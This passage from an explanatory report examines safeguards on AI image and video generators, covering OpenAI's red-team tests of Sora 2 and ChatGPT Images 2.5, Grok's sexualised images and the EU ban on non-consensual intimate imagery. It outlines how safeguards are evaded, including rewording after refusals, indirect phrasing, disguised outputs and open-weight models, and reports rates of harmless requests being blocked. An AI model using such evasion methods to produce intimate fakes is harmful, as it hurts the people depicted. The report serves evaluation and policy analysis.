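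For those launch tests, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from red-teaming. It generated videos from them with a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse requests, then measured whether the product's safeguards blocked the harmful videos and allowed the harmless ones. OpenAI reports the percentages that the system handled correctly, so the table shows 100% minus those figures.

| Type of content | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
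|---|---|---|
| Sexual, using someone's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Sexual, without a likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

The system missed the fewest harmful videos about self-harm and blocked the most harmless ones, which suggests that OpenAI set a stricter threshold for that subject. The error rates are low, but a popular product can turn a low rate into a large number of victims. If a filter that missed 1.6 per cent had screened Grok's estimated 1.8 million sexualised images, about 29,000 would still have got through. (The comparison is rough, because the Sora test covered nudity in video and much of the Grok material showed people in swimwear.)

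In September 2026, OpenAI published a test of the complete safeguards around ChatGPT Images 2.5, which comes in two versions. The company wrote difficult prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the outcomes by whether the system made a harmless picture, blocked the attempt or showed an unsafe picture.

| Unsafe pictures shown | Previous version | Images 2.5, Sunburst | Images 2.5, Flare |
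|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures is statistically significant, including the apparently large fall in sexual ones. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, on which the previous version failed four times and the new ones failed once and twice. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate could be nearly 3 per cent.

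The results show that the safeguards stopped nearly everything in the set, though how they did so varied by subject. Sunburst made a harmless picture for 77 per cent of all prompts, but for only 10 per cent of prompts for sexual content, 89 per cent of which the safeguards blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may contain errors, and the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts. A user who changes the wording after each refusal might do better, as Cisco's attackers did with most chatbots.

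### What carries over from chatbots

Indirect wording is a problem for both chatbots and image generators, because a check on the request can miss a harmful meaning that the model still responds to. Checking the output is more useful for images than for text. An attacker can sometimes get a disguised answer from a chatbot and decode it later, but a fake photograph has to look like the person and scene it depicts, so a filter can look for the features that make it convincing.

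The developer can also inspect the whole picture before anyone sees it. People expect a generator to take a little time, whereas chatbots usually display their answers as they write them. For video, the system has to examine many frames and the sound, but it can still do this before releasing the clip.

Inspecting the full image doesn't help when the harm depends on facts outside it. A picture of someone in swimwear may have been made for an advertisement with their agreement, or it may have been made against their will. Chatbots have the same difficulty with hacking requests. A generator can avoid some of this problem by refusing to alter photographs of real people, but that also blocks harmless edits.

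Open-weight image models have the same weakness as open-weight language models, since whoever runs them controls the safeguards. Users don't need a jailbreak on websites built to undress people digitally.

Availability elsewhere is a weaker defence for an image company than for a chatbot company. Sexual deepfakes were easy to find before Grok produced them. Conger and colleagues cite research finding that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok made far more images within days because it was convenient and built into a large social network. A person determined to make one fake picture may have gained little uplift from Grok, as the term is usually defined, but each new picture could still hurt somebody.

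The argument that an attacker still faces further barriers mostly fails for the same reason. Someone with a sexual fake of a classmate only has to post it. A single success therefore matters much more here, and closing the account afterwards helps the victim less. Misinformation is a partial exception, because a fake news clip has to reach people and persuade them before it does much damage, and platforms can label or remove it in the meantime.

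Image generators can also provide some of the dangerous information that chatbots do, since a picture can contain text or a diagram. OpenAI tested this by asking Images 2.5 to write answers inside pictures, using questions from the company's biology and cybersecurity evaluations. Neither version of the model reached OpenAI's High level in either field, but the company applied its biological safeguards to the pictures as a precaution.

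### The European ban on intimate imagery

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI-made intimate images of real people without their explicit consent and on AI-made child sexual abuse material. The ban covers providers that put systems for making this material on the market and people who use a system to make it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

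Whether a provider breaks the law depends partly on how reliable its safeguards are, which is close to what chatbot tests measure. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider can break the ban even if it didn't intend its system for this use. The ban applies if the system would foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material and lacks reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely.

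Providers must also account for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". That wording seems to cover a jailbreak that anyone can type, but probably not retraining a downloaded model. When people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective action, and the law takes into account how it released the system, including as open source. A company can therefore comply without a perfect filter, though it would struggle to defend one that lets through what its main competitors block.

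UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, links the ban to outrage over Grok's images, including a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. But the ban's rule on adults covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The law's explanatory text excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so many of the bikini images would fall outside the ban. Other laws may still apply to them.

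A separate duty to mark AI-made content also widened on 2 December. Generators already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must now mark their output in a form that software can read (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This should help people identify fakes, but only those from companies that comply.

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps off their services. It is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.
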